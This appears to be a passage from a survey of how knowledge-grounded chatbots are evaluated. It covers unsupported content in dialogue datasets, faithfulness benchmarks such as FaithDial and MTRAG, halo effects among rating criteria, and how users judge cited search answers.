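In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the human replies that such models learn from. Two linguists labelled 200 replies from each of the three datasets. They separated wholly unsupported replies from partly unsupported ones, and added an "uncooperative" label for replies that the source supports but that don't fit the conversation.

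| Label | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Supported but uncooperative | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Partly unsupported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| Wholly unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Generic | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

In all three datasets, more than 60% of the replies contained something that the source didn't support. Dziri and colleagues call this "hallucination", a term that usually refers to a model making things up. Here it also covers people's real opinions, feelings and experiences, which were more than half of the unsupported content (50.9% in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat). Much of the rest was factual information from elsewhere, some of it true.

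The rate of unsupported content depends on who judges the replies and which replies they see. Crowd workers who labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia found unsupported content in 74.4%, compared with 62% for the linguists. The linguists judged about a third of that dataset's replies to be supported, including the uncooperative ones, which is twice the AIS figure of 15.6%. The linguists' sample was random, while the AIS sample contained only replies to questions, which probably explains some of the difference.

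The linguists also labelled replies from models trained on these datasets. GPT-2 added unsupported content even more often than people did, in 81.2% of its replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. CTRL, which used the same kind of controls as the T5 model that scored 92.4% under AIS, added unsupported content in only 36%. But another 42% of CTRL's replies were uncooperative, and most of these copied large parts of the source without adapting them to the conversation.

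The source supported 61.5% of CTRL's replies and 32.7% of those written by people. When replies must also fit the conversation, the figures fall to 19.5% and 24.1%, a gap that could be due to chance with 200 replies each. AIS raters had to ignore relevance, so the 92.4% may include many replies that are supported but don't fit the conversation.

### Faithfulness alongside other qualities

A chatbot might become more faithful if it learned from better examples. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, had workers rewrite Wizard of Wikipedia conversations so that the wizard's replies kept to the supplied text. In one original conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs, and the wizard claims to love it. In the new version, the wizard says it is a bot and can't surf, then gives a fact about surfers from the source.

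The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the researchers' audit of the original dataset, so people can write faithful replies when asked to.

The researchers then trained eight models, three on the original conversations and five with the new ones, and had people rate 200 replies from each, 1,600 in all, using the two AIS steps. If a reply was faithful, raters also scored it from 1 to 4 on three other qualities. Cooperativeness meant fitting the previous message and being helpful. Engagingness meant encouraging the other person to respond and moving the conversation on. Abstractiveness meant rephrasing the source's information instead of copying it. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across the ratings.

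Four of the models, all versions of T5, show the main results:

| Model and training data | Unsupported content | Cooperativeness | Abstractiveness | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, original conversations | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| T5, FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| T5-CTRL, FaithDial | 20.8% | 2.55 | 1.42 | 2.10 |
| T5-InfoNCE, FaithDial | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

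The most faithful model, T5-InfoNCE, also scored highest on all the other criteria. Its training included telling faithful replies from unfaithful ones. By contrast, T5-CTRL, whose training encouraged it to reuse the source's words, was slightly more faithful than plain T5 but over a point less cooperative and a point less abstractive. Its lower scores therefore seem to come from copying rather than from faithfulness itself.

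These averages include only the faithful replies, so they favor some models more than others. For T5 trained on the original conversations, the engagingness score leaves out more than half the replies. Those replies contain invented content, such as a love of surfing, and raters might have found them the most engaging. The published table also lists an average abstractiveness of 0.92 for T5-CTRL trained on the original conversations, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

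Dziri and colleagues tested the approach on Topical-Chat by comparing a T5 trained on FaithDial's edited conversations with one trained on Topical-Chat itself. The FaithDial model had unsupported content in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% for the Topical-Chat model, but it scored lower on cooperativeness (3.07 against 3.53) and engagingness (2.20 against 2.56).

### Longer replies in 2025 and 2026

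Replies in the older datasets are usually a sentence or two, but newer systems often write a paragraph or more from several documents. A single yes-or-no label on a reply that long doesn't show where the problem is. Chen and colleagues had annotators label each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. The supplementary label is for remarks such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article", and counts as faithful.

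The whole answer is judged by the strictest label given to any of its sentences. In one worked example, a model answers a question about the Battle of Gettysburg in three sentences. The source supports the first and the last. The second gives the right place but adds that there were over 50,000 casualties, a number that isn't in the source, so that sentence is labeled "not mentioned" and the whole answer is rated unfaithful.

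This rule suits readers who need to trust every sentence, but long answers are more likely to fail it. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a three-sentence answer passes about 86% of the time and a ten-sentence answer about 60%. A system that writes longer answers can therefore look less faithful even if its sentences are just as reliable. Chen and colleagues also planned to release the labels for individual sentences so that others can combine them differently.

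Their annotators managed to separate contradictions from unsupported additions, which had not worked in the BEGIN pilot, though both labels lead to the same verdict. It probably helped that they judged one sentence at a time and had a rule to choose "contradicted" in close calls.

The benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers to single questions, not conversations. About 35% of the answers were unfaithful, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often models make things up, because the researchers deliberately picked questions where one model's answer shared few words with the correct one. Checking was also much harder than in Wizard of Wikipedia, where the supplied text averages 27 words. The articles in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, and a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time after training, so the researchers collected up to six votes on an answer.

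*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) evaluates conversational systems that search a collection of documents and write replies from the passages they find. The researchers built 110 conversations at IBM, averaging almost eight questions each. Three annotators scored replies from 1 to 4 for faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness. On the 152 questions that the passages could at least partly answer, the reference replies averaged 3.8 for faithfulness, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, both averaged 3.5. Both models scored within a tenth of a point of the references on naturalness and appropriateness.

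The annotators who produced the MTRAG references had instructions to be faithful, unlike the people in Wizard of Wikipedia. They started from a model's draft and corrected it in 92% of cases. The raters apparently came from the same team, so they may have favoured replies written the way they had learned to write. The four-point scale also makes the results hard to compare with AIS, because an average of 3.5 could mean that half the replies had a small fault or that a sixth were entirely made up.

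MTRAG also has a looser definition of support, since Katsis and colleagues accept it from either the passages or the earlier turns. In a QReCC conversation about the band the Verve, a chatbot repeated part of one of its earlier messages, and all five AIS raters marked the reply as not attributable because the source passage didn't back it up. Under MTRAG's definition, the same reply could count as faithful. Annotators had already corrected the earlier turns in MTRAG, but in a live conversation, a chatbot's earlier mistake could count as support for a later one.

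The automatic scores used by Katsis and colleagues take into account whether the passages contain an answer. If they don't, a reply that admits this gets 1 and any attempt to answer gets 0. If they do, "I don't know" gets 0. This removes the advantage of always replying "I don't know", which the generic label in BEGIN can't do, but someone has to decide beforehand which questions have an answer.

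*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, raises the share of questions that the passages can't fully answer from 15% to 28%. Automatic judges scored the replies. Most models still did worse on the unanswerable questions, but DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models often said that they had no answer, which no model in the earlier study had done well. All the models did poorly on ambiguous questions. They tended to pick one plausible meaning and answer that when they should have asked the user what they meant, and such a reply can be fully attributable to a passage without answering the question the user intended.

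## How scores on different criteria move together

Scoring a reply on several criteria is useful only if raters can judge each one separately. Suppose a rater gives a reply top marks for interest because she enjoys its joke about an octopus's three hearts. Liking the reply may also lead her to score it a little higher for naturalness and coherence. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on it from as early as 1920.

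Scores can also rise and fall together because the qualities they measure are related. A garbled reply is unnatural, hard to follow and unlikely to make good use of a fact, so a careful rater will mark it down on all three. Both explanations predict a correlation, so the correlation alone doesn't show which is right.

### Average scores for six kinds of reply

Mehri and Eskenazi published average scores for the six replies they collected for each Topical-Chat conversation. In one setting, their chatbot always picked the most likely next word. In the other three, it chose at random from the most likely words, and a higher setting number means it had more words to choose from.

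| Source of the reply | Understandability (out of 1) | Naturalness (out of 3) | Context (out of 3) | Interest (out of 3) | Knowledge use (out of 1) | Overall (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, new reply | 0.99 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 2.90 | 0.96 | 4.80 |
| Person, reference reply | 0.95 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.64 | 0.72 | 4.25 |
| Chatbot, likeliest word | 0.60 | 2.08 | 2.13 | 1.94 | 0.47 | 2.76 |
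| Chatbot, random (0.3) | 0.51 | 2.02 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 0.42 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot, random (0.5) | 0.48 | 1.92 | 1.93 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 2.29 |
| Chatbot, random (0.7) | 0.52 | 2.01 | 1.87 | 1.80 | 0.37 | 2.39 |

Pearson's r between the columns for naturalness and knowledge use is 0.98, but this is weak evidence that raters hardly distinguished the two. Four of the six rows come from one small model, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between people, who did well on both criteria, and that model, which did badly on both.

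Scores on two criteria can also be strongly correlated across group averages but only weakly correlated across single replies. Suppose that 90% of people's replies are natural and 80% use the fact, while the figures for a chatbot are 50% and 40%. Suppose too that within each group, natural and unnatural replies are equally likely to use the fact. If the groups are the same size, the correlation is 1 across the two groups' averages but only 0.18 across single replies.

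Mehri and Eskenazi also collected scores for PersonaChat, a dataset in which the supplied text describes a character for the speaker to play. Two chatbots averaged 2.63 and 2.64 for naturalness but only 0.08 and 0.47, respectively, for knowledge use. The chatbot with the highest score for interest, 2.56, got only 0.17 for knowledge use. Raters could evidently find replies natural or interesting without crediting them with using the text.

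Mixing very different systems can produce high correlations in live conversations too. In *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021), coherence correlated at 0.78 with perceived accuracy and at 0.69 with likeability across 100 participants, who were in groups that used different systems. One system chose topics at random, and another was a person posing as a chatbot.

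### Evidence from single replies

One of Mehri and Eskenazi's automatic measures offers a better clue to whether Topical-Chat's raters judged the criteria separately. It estimates how likely the fact and the reply are to belong together, without using the conversation. Across single replies, its Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.45 for knowledge use and 0.41 for interest, but only 0.20 for understandability, 0.18 for context and 0.16 for naturalness. If raters had scored one general impression five times, the measure should have correlated about equally with all five criteria.

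Interest and knowledge use seem closely linked, partly because the rubric gives top marks for interest to any reply that presents an interesting fact. Deng and colleagues tried using their engagingness formula to predict the knowledge-use ratings, and vice versa. On Topical-Chat, this swap sometimes improved the match, although the best versions of their formulas still matched the intended ratings better.

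In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) asked 38 people nearly the same six questions about a negotiation exercise. Half the replies came from the exercise's human-written script and half from a version of Llama 3 further trained on such exercises. Across 874 individual ratings, overall quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with interest, 0.57 with context and 0.50 with naturalness. Some of this correlation may only reflect generous raters, because a person who scores everything high raises all the correlations.

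Even so, these raters distinguished between the criteria. Llama's replies scored higher for knowledge use, but average scores on the other five questions did not differ significantly. When participants had to choose the reply that fitted best, fewer than half chose Llama's at 20 of the 23 turns. With a strong halo effect, the scripted replies would probably have scored higher for knowledge use too.

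### What goes into overall quality

Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from a weighted sum of the other five. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.9654 with the actual overall scores. They conclude that the five criteria are thorough and contain enough information to reflect the quality of a reply.

A simpler explanation is that the raters followed their instructions to base the overall score on their other answers. The regression can't reveal a quality they never considered, such as attribution, since no question asked whether the fact supported the reply. It could predict the overall scores perfectly even if the raters had missed every false statement.

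An experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) supports this explanation. One group of crowd workers checked model outputs for ten types of error and then gave an overall score. Another group gave only an overall score, using whatever standards they liked. For almost every type of error, the first group's error judgments correlated more strongly with their own overall scores than with the second group's. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that the checklist influenced the later score. Personal opinion may also contribute, because someone who wrongly sees an error in a reply will probably give it a lower overall score, while another rater won't.

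They then used the first group's error labels to predict the second group's overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. Requests for summaries included the whole article, so misrepresenting information in them is close to a failure of attribution. The first group may have missed many of these errors, so their small effect on the score doesn't prove that people cared little about them.

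Mehri and Eskenazi also fitted a separate regression for each of five raters. One rater emphasized naturalness more and another knowledge use, though all five generally expected a good reply to be natural, interesting and relevant to the conversation. Two raters could therefore give a chatbot that recites facts in stiff prose different overall scores, even if they score it the same on all five criteria.

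The published weights probably make the raters look more alike than they were. Mehri and Eskenazi converted each rater's weights with a softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If a rater's original weights were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the shares would be about 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16%, so a criterion the rater ignored would still appear to count for 16%. Correlation between criteria is also a problem, because if interesting replies are nearly always the ones that use the fact, a regression can't reliably show which of those qualities the rater valued.

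### Ratings of whole conversations

Criteria can overlap even more when people judge a whole conversation. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022), in *FineD-Eval*, analysed the FED dataset, in which five judges rated each chatbot conversation on ten qualities and overall. Every pair of criteria had a positive Spearman correlation, from 0.38 to 0.88. Some of the closest pairs were:

| Pair of qualities | Correlation |
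|---|---|
| Topic depth and informativeness | 0.84 |
| Coherence and understanding | 0.83 |
| Likability and informativeness | 0.82 |
| Likability and flexibility | 0.82 |
| Topic depth and diversity | 0.80 |

Zhang and colleagues treated consistency, inquisitiveness and error recovery as separate because none of them had a correlation of at least 0.75 with any other quality. Noise may partly explain this for consistency, since judges agreed least about it and unreliable scores tend to correlate weakly with everything.

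Informativeness scores correlated closely with scores for both likability and topic depth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people like knowledgeable chatbots, which would mean the qualities themselves are related. But judges who already like a chatbot may also overrate its knowledge, which would produce the same correlations.

*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) found a more uneven pattern in 3,316 ratings of chatbot conversations that another group had collected. Scores for "interesting" and "enjoyable" correlated at 0.76, but scores for making sense, avoiding repetition and asking enough questions correlated weakly with most other criteria. These are Kendall correlations, which are usually lower than Spearman ones. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the FED range of 0.38 to 0.88 would be roughly 0.26 to 0.70 on Kendall's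 scale.

Scores for asking questions correlated somewhat less with the other scores in both datasets, possibly because a rater can notice whether a chatbot asks questions without deciding whether she likes it, which is harder with "interesting" or "likable". Narrower criteria about visible behaviour may therefore be less prone to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences her scores on individual criteria.

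### Confident wording and missed errors

A reply's tone can also affect scores for accuracy. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer cautiously, assertively or with no particular attitude. Crowd workers then checked the answers for errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset more carefully.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowd workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: crowd workers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
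|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowd workers found the fewest. Ranking the three styles by the crowd workers' figures would have put them in exactly the wrong order. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased, but the gap is large. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants crowd workers to judge attribution, because a chatbot could score better just by sounding confident.

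However, the instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) isolated tone by changing only words such as "perhaps" and "definitely". Each of their 800 participants read one AI-written explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.

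Those percentages appear to include explanations with no planted error, which participants flagged 15.5% of the time, so they aren't pure detection rates. After adjusting for the type of error, Park and colleagues still found that confident wording cut the odds of a report by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but barely changed how much participants agreed with the AI or said they trusted it. Confident wording may make people less likely to check. This pattern doesn't look like a typical halo effect, in which a better general impression raises the other scores.

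### Telling a halo from real overlap

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested whether a rater's scores on different traits still move together after allowing for the quality of each text. Trained raters had scored school essays on several traits, and the raw scores for different traits correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. Sunkavalli then used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the trait. The parts of the scores that the model couldn't predict correlated at only 0.00 to 0.26, which suggests that most of the raw correlation came from good writers being good at several things.

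However, the estimated halo depends heavily on how the model defines an essay's true quality. When Sunkavalli fitted the model to human and AI scores together, the estimates for the same human raters rose to between 0.36 and 0.59.

Experiments avoid this problem by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a test that swapped the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" on the same literary texts. Most judgments, including those of voice and naturalness, tended to favour whichever text had the human label. Judgments of clarity and coherence depended more on the text itself.

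Hosking and colleagues made a similar comparison by showing some replies with the wrong prompt. Raters rightly marked these replies as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. The instructions had told raters to pass correct but irrelevant information on the factuality question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression affected the other answers. If so, it didn't affect all of them, since raters didn't report more repetition or formatting errors.

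Researchers can also give each criterion to different people, so that one person's liking for a reply can't affect several scores. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser did this in *RankME* (2018), using short texts that three systems generated from structured data. When the same crowd workers scored all the criteria on six-point scales, naturalness and overall quality correlated at 0.54. When each criterion was scored in a separate task, the correlation was −0.01.

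Most of the original 0.54 correlation between naturalness and quality must have come from the workers rather than the texts, through a halo effect or because some workers were more generous than others. If some texts had been better on both criteria, different workers should have noticed, but they barely agreed on either one. The intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement) were 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality.

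However, the correlation between informativeness and overall quality rose from 0.00 to 0.54 when workers rated them in separate tasks. Novikova and colleagues think this is because workers saw the source data when they judged either of these, but not when they judged naturalness. The information shown to raters can therefore make scores correlate even when no rater gives both.

The same method would work for Topical-Chat. One group could score naturalness without seeing the fact, a second could score context from the conversation alone, and a third could check the reply against the fact. If naturalness and knowledge use still correlated among replies from the same chatbot, a halo effect could not be the reason. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) points out that this method is expensive because each reply needs several sets of raters.

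## Ratings by people who talk with the chatbot

In a live test, the rater is the person talking with the chatbot. This is closer to how people use chatbots than scoring replies that someone else received, but the rater usually can't see the knowledge supplied to the chatbot.

### Liking and Wikipedia overlap

Dinan and colleagues tested four chatbots in live conversation. Two were retrieval models, which choose a reply from messages people wrote in the training conversations, and two were generative models, which write a new reply word by word. One model of each kind could draw on Wikipedia passages. After chatting about a topic they picked, crowd workers gave a liking score out of 5, which the paper calls engagingness. For comparison, the researchers collected 100 conversations between two people, only one of whom gave a rating. In all, 464 workers rated 546 conversations.

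The table also shows how much a partner's messages overlapped with the first ten sentences of the topic's Wikipedia page, measured as an F1 score out of 100. The score is high only if many of the partner's words appear in those sentences and many of the words in those sentences appear in the messages. "Familiar" topics are those that also occur in the chatbots' training data.

| Conversation partner | Liking, familiar topics | Overlap, familiar topics | Liking, new topics | Overlap, new topics |
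|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.13 | 11.1 | 4.34 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval model with knowledge | 3.43 | 23.4 | 3.14 | 16.3 |
| Retrieval model without knowledge | 3.33 | 19.8 | 3.12 | 13.7 |
| Generative model with knowledge | 2.92 | 30.0 | 2.93 | 26.2 |
| Generative model without knowledge | 2.11 | 15.3 | 2.54 | 10.1 |

Workers liked talking to people most, although people's messages had the lowest overlap with Wikipedia on familiar topics and almost the lowest on new ones. The generative model with knowledge had the highest overlap, but workers liked it less than the retrieval model with knowledge.

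Workers liked the generative model significantly more when it had access to Wikipedia, and access made no significant difference for the retrieval model, so these ratings are not evidence that knowledge puts people off. The people in this test also had no Wikipedia passages to read, and mostly made small talk. The wizards in the original dataset, who did have passages, scored about 43 for overlap.

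Dinan and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that the generative model with knowledge copied long fragments of Wikipedia and often gave information without inviting a response, which may be why it did poorly. In a chat about dairy farming, it said it loved cow's milk, "especially since the iphone is used in the iphone". The retrieval model's replies sounded more natural because people had written them, but on new topics it often had nothing suitable to choose from. When a worker asked about the most popular place to visit in Ireland, it recommended Thrace, Crete and the Ionian Islands.

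### A set of boxes for every reply

Later studies from the same company, Facebook, asked raters about knowledge directly. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, tested a chatbot that writes a query, searches Bing with it and bases its reply on the results. They compared it with a similar chatbot that couldn't search. Each crowd worker played a character with a particular interest, such as a tennis fan, in a conversation of 15 messages, eight of them from the chatbot. After each of the chatbot's messages, the worker ticked whichever of four boxes applied: consistent, knowledgeable, factually incorrect and engaging. At the end, the worker rated the chatbot's overall engagingness out of 5.

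Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, used the same procedure to test SeeKeR, a chatbot that searches the web, picks out the relevant text from the results, and then writes its reply. The rater sees only the reply. They compared SeeKeR with two earlier chatbots, BlenderBot 1, which can't search, and BlenderBot 2, which can. Both studies collected about 100 conversations per chatbot, or 750 to 800 rated replies.

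| Study | Chatbot | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komeili and colleagues | Without search | 38.6% | 7.1% | 69.9% | 3.64 |
| Komeili and colleagues | With search | 46.5% | 5.3% | 81.4% | 3.73 |
| Shuster and colleagues | BlenderBot 1 | 36.2% | 9.1% | 78.7% | 4.1 |
| Shuster and colleagues | BlenderBot 2 | 27.9% | 4.2% | 83.5% | 4.4 |
| Shuster and colleagues | SeeKeR | 46.5% | 3.9% | 90.4% | 4.2 |

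In the first study, the chatbot with search did better on every measure, but the difference in factual errors is small (about 40 replies against 54) and could easily be chance.

In the second study, raters ticked both "knowledgeable" and "engaging" for 44% of SeeKeR's replies, compared with 29% for BlenderBot 1 and 22% for BlenderBot 2. Of the replies they found knowledgeable, they also found 95% of SeeKeR's engaging, compared with about 79% for each of the older chatbots.

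These percentages imply that about 85% of the BlenderBot 2 replies that raters did not mark as knowledgeable were engaging, compared with about 87% for SeeKeR. BlenderBot 2's knowledgeable replies were therefore less likely to be engaging than its other replies, while SeeKeR's were more likely. Whether knowledge makes a reply more engaging seems to depend on how the chatbot presents it.

The final ratings instead put BlenderBot 2 ahead of SeeKeR. Shuster and colleagues found it much harder to get statistically significant results from these ratings, because each conversation produces only one, and put them in an appendix. They claim only that SeeKeR is more engaging per turn. The boxes supply about eight times as many data points, but eight judgments from one person in one conversation are weaker evidence than eight from different people.

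### What a "knowledgeable" tick can mean

The instructions in the SeeKeR study define a knowledgeable reply as one with "some knowledgeable, correct information". A rater who isn't given a source must judge correctness from what she already knows or from how plausible the reply sounds. She could look it up, but each turn has a three-minute limit. She may therefore tick "knowledgeable" because she recognised the fact or because it was new to her and sounded right, and may leave "factually incorrect" unticked because the reply was accurate or because she couldn't tell whether it was.

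In one of the Wizard of Wikipedia tests, a worker said that Granny Smith apples were their favourite. The generative model replied that people had grown them for thousands of years in Asia and Europe. That is true of apples in general, but the Granny Smith dates from the nineteenth century. The worker answered that the apples had been around "way longer than I thought". Someone who reacts like this would probably tick "knowledgeable" and leave "factually incorrect" unticked.

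Shuster and colleagues also tested a version of SeeKeR that could both chat and continue a piece of text. In conversation, raters marked 2.9% of its replies as factually incorrect. In a separate test, the same model completed sentences about topics in the news, and annotators who could search the web to check the completions found false information in 42% of them. The ability to check explains only part of the gap, because recent news is difficult and many chat replies contain no facts at all. Even so, 2.9% is not a safe estimate of how often the model gets facts wrong.

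The tick also doesn't measure knowledge use or attribution, because the rater can't see the source. When Rashkin and colleagues showed raters the source, only about a fifth of the original Wizard of Wikipedia system's interpretable replies were judged attributable to it. Even with web search, BlenderBot 2 had its replies ticked as knowledgeable less often than BlenderBot 1, which relied on what it had learned in training. A version of BlenderBot 2 with different initial training got the tick for 68% of its replies, the highest figure in the study, but raters found its replies engaging less often than those of the original BlenderBot 2.

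The box measures whether the chatbot comes across as knowledgeable, which is useful to know about a conversation partner as long as nobody reports it as accuracy.

### Which format separates which chatbots

A score out of 5 after each conversation is an imprecise measure, partly because some people rate more generously than others. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, proposed a different format. A rater reads two finished conversations side by side, with the two speakers being compared shown in colour and their partners in grey, and answers one question, such as which speaker is more knowledgeable. The researchers tried 13 wordings on pairs with an obvious winner and kept those that produced the most agreement. When asked which speaker was more boring, 70% of raters agreed, but 87% agreed when asked to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which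 was more interesting.

Li and colleagues then had new raters compare the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations on new topics side by side. The four chatbots and the human partners make ten possible pairs. The original scores out of 5 showed a significant difference in engagingness for six of the pairs, and the side-by-side choices showed one for eight.

The new format was more sensitive overall, but it changed some results. Workers who had chatted with a person gave an average rating of 4.34, compared with 3.12 for the retrieval model without knowledge. But when others read the transcripts, only 48% said they would rather talk for a long time to the person than to that model. Dinan and colleagues had noticed that this model tended to change the subject abruptly. Someone who has just asked a question would easily notice that, but a reader skimming two conversations may not mind, especially when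 people originally wrote all the replies.

When asked which of the two models with access to Wikipedia was more knowledgeable, 70% of readers chose the retrieval model, although the generative model's messages overlapped far more with Wikipedia. Dinan and colleagues had found that the generative model was generally accurate, while the retrieval model often got facts wrong on new topics. Readers chose the retrieval model with access to Wikipedia over the version without it 49% of the time, so access made no visible difference. Readers, like conversation partners, seem to have judged how knowledgeable a speaker sounded.

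When Shuster and colleagues used this format for SeeKeR, with about 70 judgments per pair, 67% of raters found it more knowledgeable than BlenderBot 2. However, 57% found BlenderBot 1 more engaging than SeeKeR, the opposite of the result from the boxes. None of the engagingness results were significant, so they don't overturn the earlier finding, but they leave open whether SeeKeR is more engaging over a whole conversation. Some raters who preferred another chatbot complained that SeeKeR was repetitive or asked too many questions, faults that ratings of single replies tend to miss.

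Li and colleagues also tried a cheaper version in which each chatbot talks to itself and people compare the transcripts. This mostly gave the same ranking, but one chatbot did much worse without a human partner. Raters chose it over a simple baseline 55% of the time when both had talked with people, but only 26% when both had talked to themselves.

Smith and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of formats. They compared a large version of BlenderBot 1 with three other chatbots: the same one without a minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and a version with no extra training on conversations. The earlier figures from this study show which chatbot workers preferred, while the table shows how often they found the large BlenderBot more interesting. Where workers chose between chatbots at every turn, the table gives the share of conversations in which they picked the large BlenderBot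 on most turns after the first. Where workers rated only one chatbot at a time, the researchers drew random pairs of ratings and counted which was higher.

| Format | Against shorter replies | Against smaller version | Against version without conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a reply at every turn | 84% | 55% | 85% |
| Choose between finished conversations | 85% | 59% | 59% |
| Choose between chatbots talking to themselves | 73% | 57% | 64% |
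| Mark each reply yes or no | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Score the whole conversation | 65% | 64% | 70% |

Formats that compared two chatbots side by side were much better at separating long replies from short ones. Choosing between the chatbots at every turn worked best when one of them had no conversation training and often gave replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that such replies stand out to someone in the middle of the conversation, as the abrupt changes of subject may have done in the Wizard of Wikipedia tests. The difference in model size was hard to detect in any format, but scores for the whole conversation showed it most clearly.

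A larger gap is better evidence only if the winner really is better, which Smith and colleagues assumed from the start. They also point out that seeing two replies together makes a difference in length more obvious. Workers who chose at every turn picked the large BlenderBot over the version with shorter replies about 70% of the time, but counting by conversation raises this to 84%. Users normally talk to one chatbot at a time, so both the side-by-side view and the method of counting may exaggerate a difference they would barely notice. Minor details can also sway a direct comparison. On the first turn, workers preferred the smaller version about 70% of the time, apparently because it was more likely to say hello.

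These comparisons suggest that developers worried about irrelevant facts should collect judgments during the conversation. They can't show which format is best at detecting poor use of knowledge, because they didn't include a supplied text.

### Users of chatbots that search the web

Many current chatbots search the web and link to their sources, so users can check the replies. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge such replies. On a public website, users typed their own questions, two unnamed models answered with clickable citations, and users could vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025, the researchers collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes on 13 models.

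Unlike the crowd workers in the earlier studies, these voters had their own reasons for asking. That makes them better judges of whether an answer is useful, but not necessarily of whether it is right. In a check of 100 votes, experts agreed with the user 68% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement, since only the user knows why they asked the question.

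To find out which features went with winning, they used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength for each chatbot from its wins and losses, and added the differences between the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots. Each d is a scaled difference between their answers, such as the difference in the number of citations, and each β measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. β was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations, so users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

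For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in either would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Users apparently gave nearly as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

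Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. An answer with many citations may also cover more ground, and users may have voted for it for that reason. The "irrelevant" category also includes claims that differ only subtly from the cited page, which even a careful reader could miss. But the result is what one would expect if most people see a link and don't open it.

Users seem to have responded to better content as well as to the links. In another test, the researchers put two versions of the same Gemini model, one with search and one without, on a general chat site and hid the citations. Votes were about evenly split overall, but users significantly preferred the version with search when they wanted to look up a fact.

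Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, recorded how 12 students used the references in answers from nine systems, including ChatGPT and Claude. They asked the students to evaluate the accuracy of the answers but did not mention the references. The students rarely used them, even when judging accuracy. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of only about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poorer references. The study is small and the systems date from July 2025, but the pattern fits the Search Arena votes.

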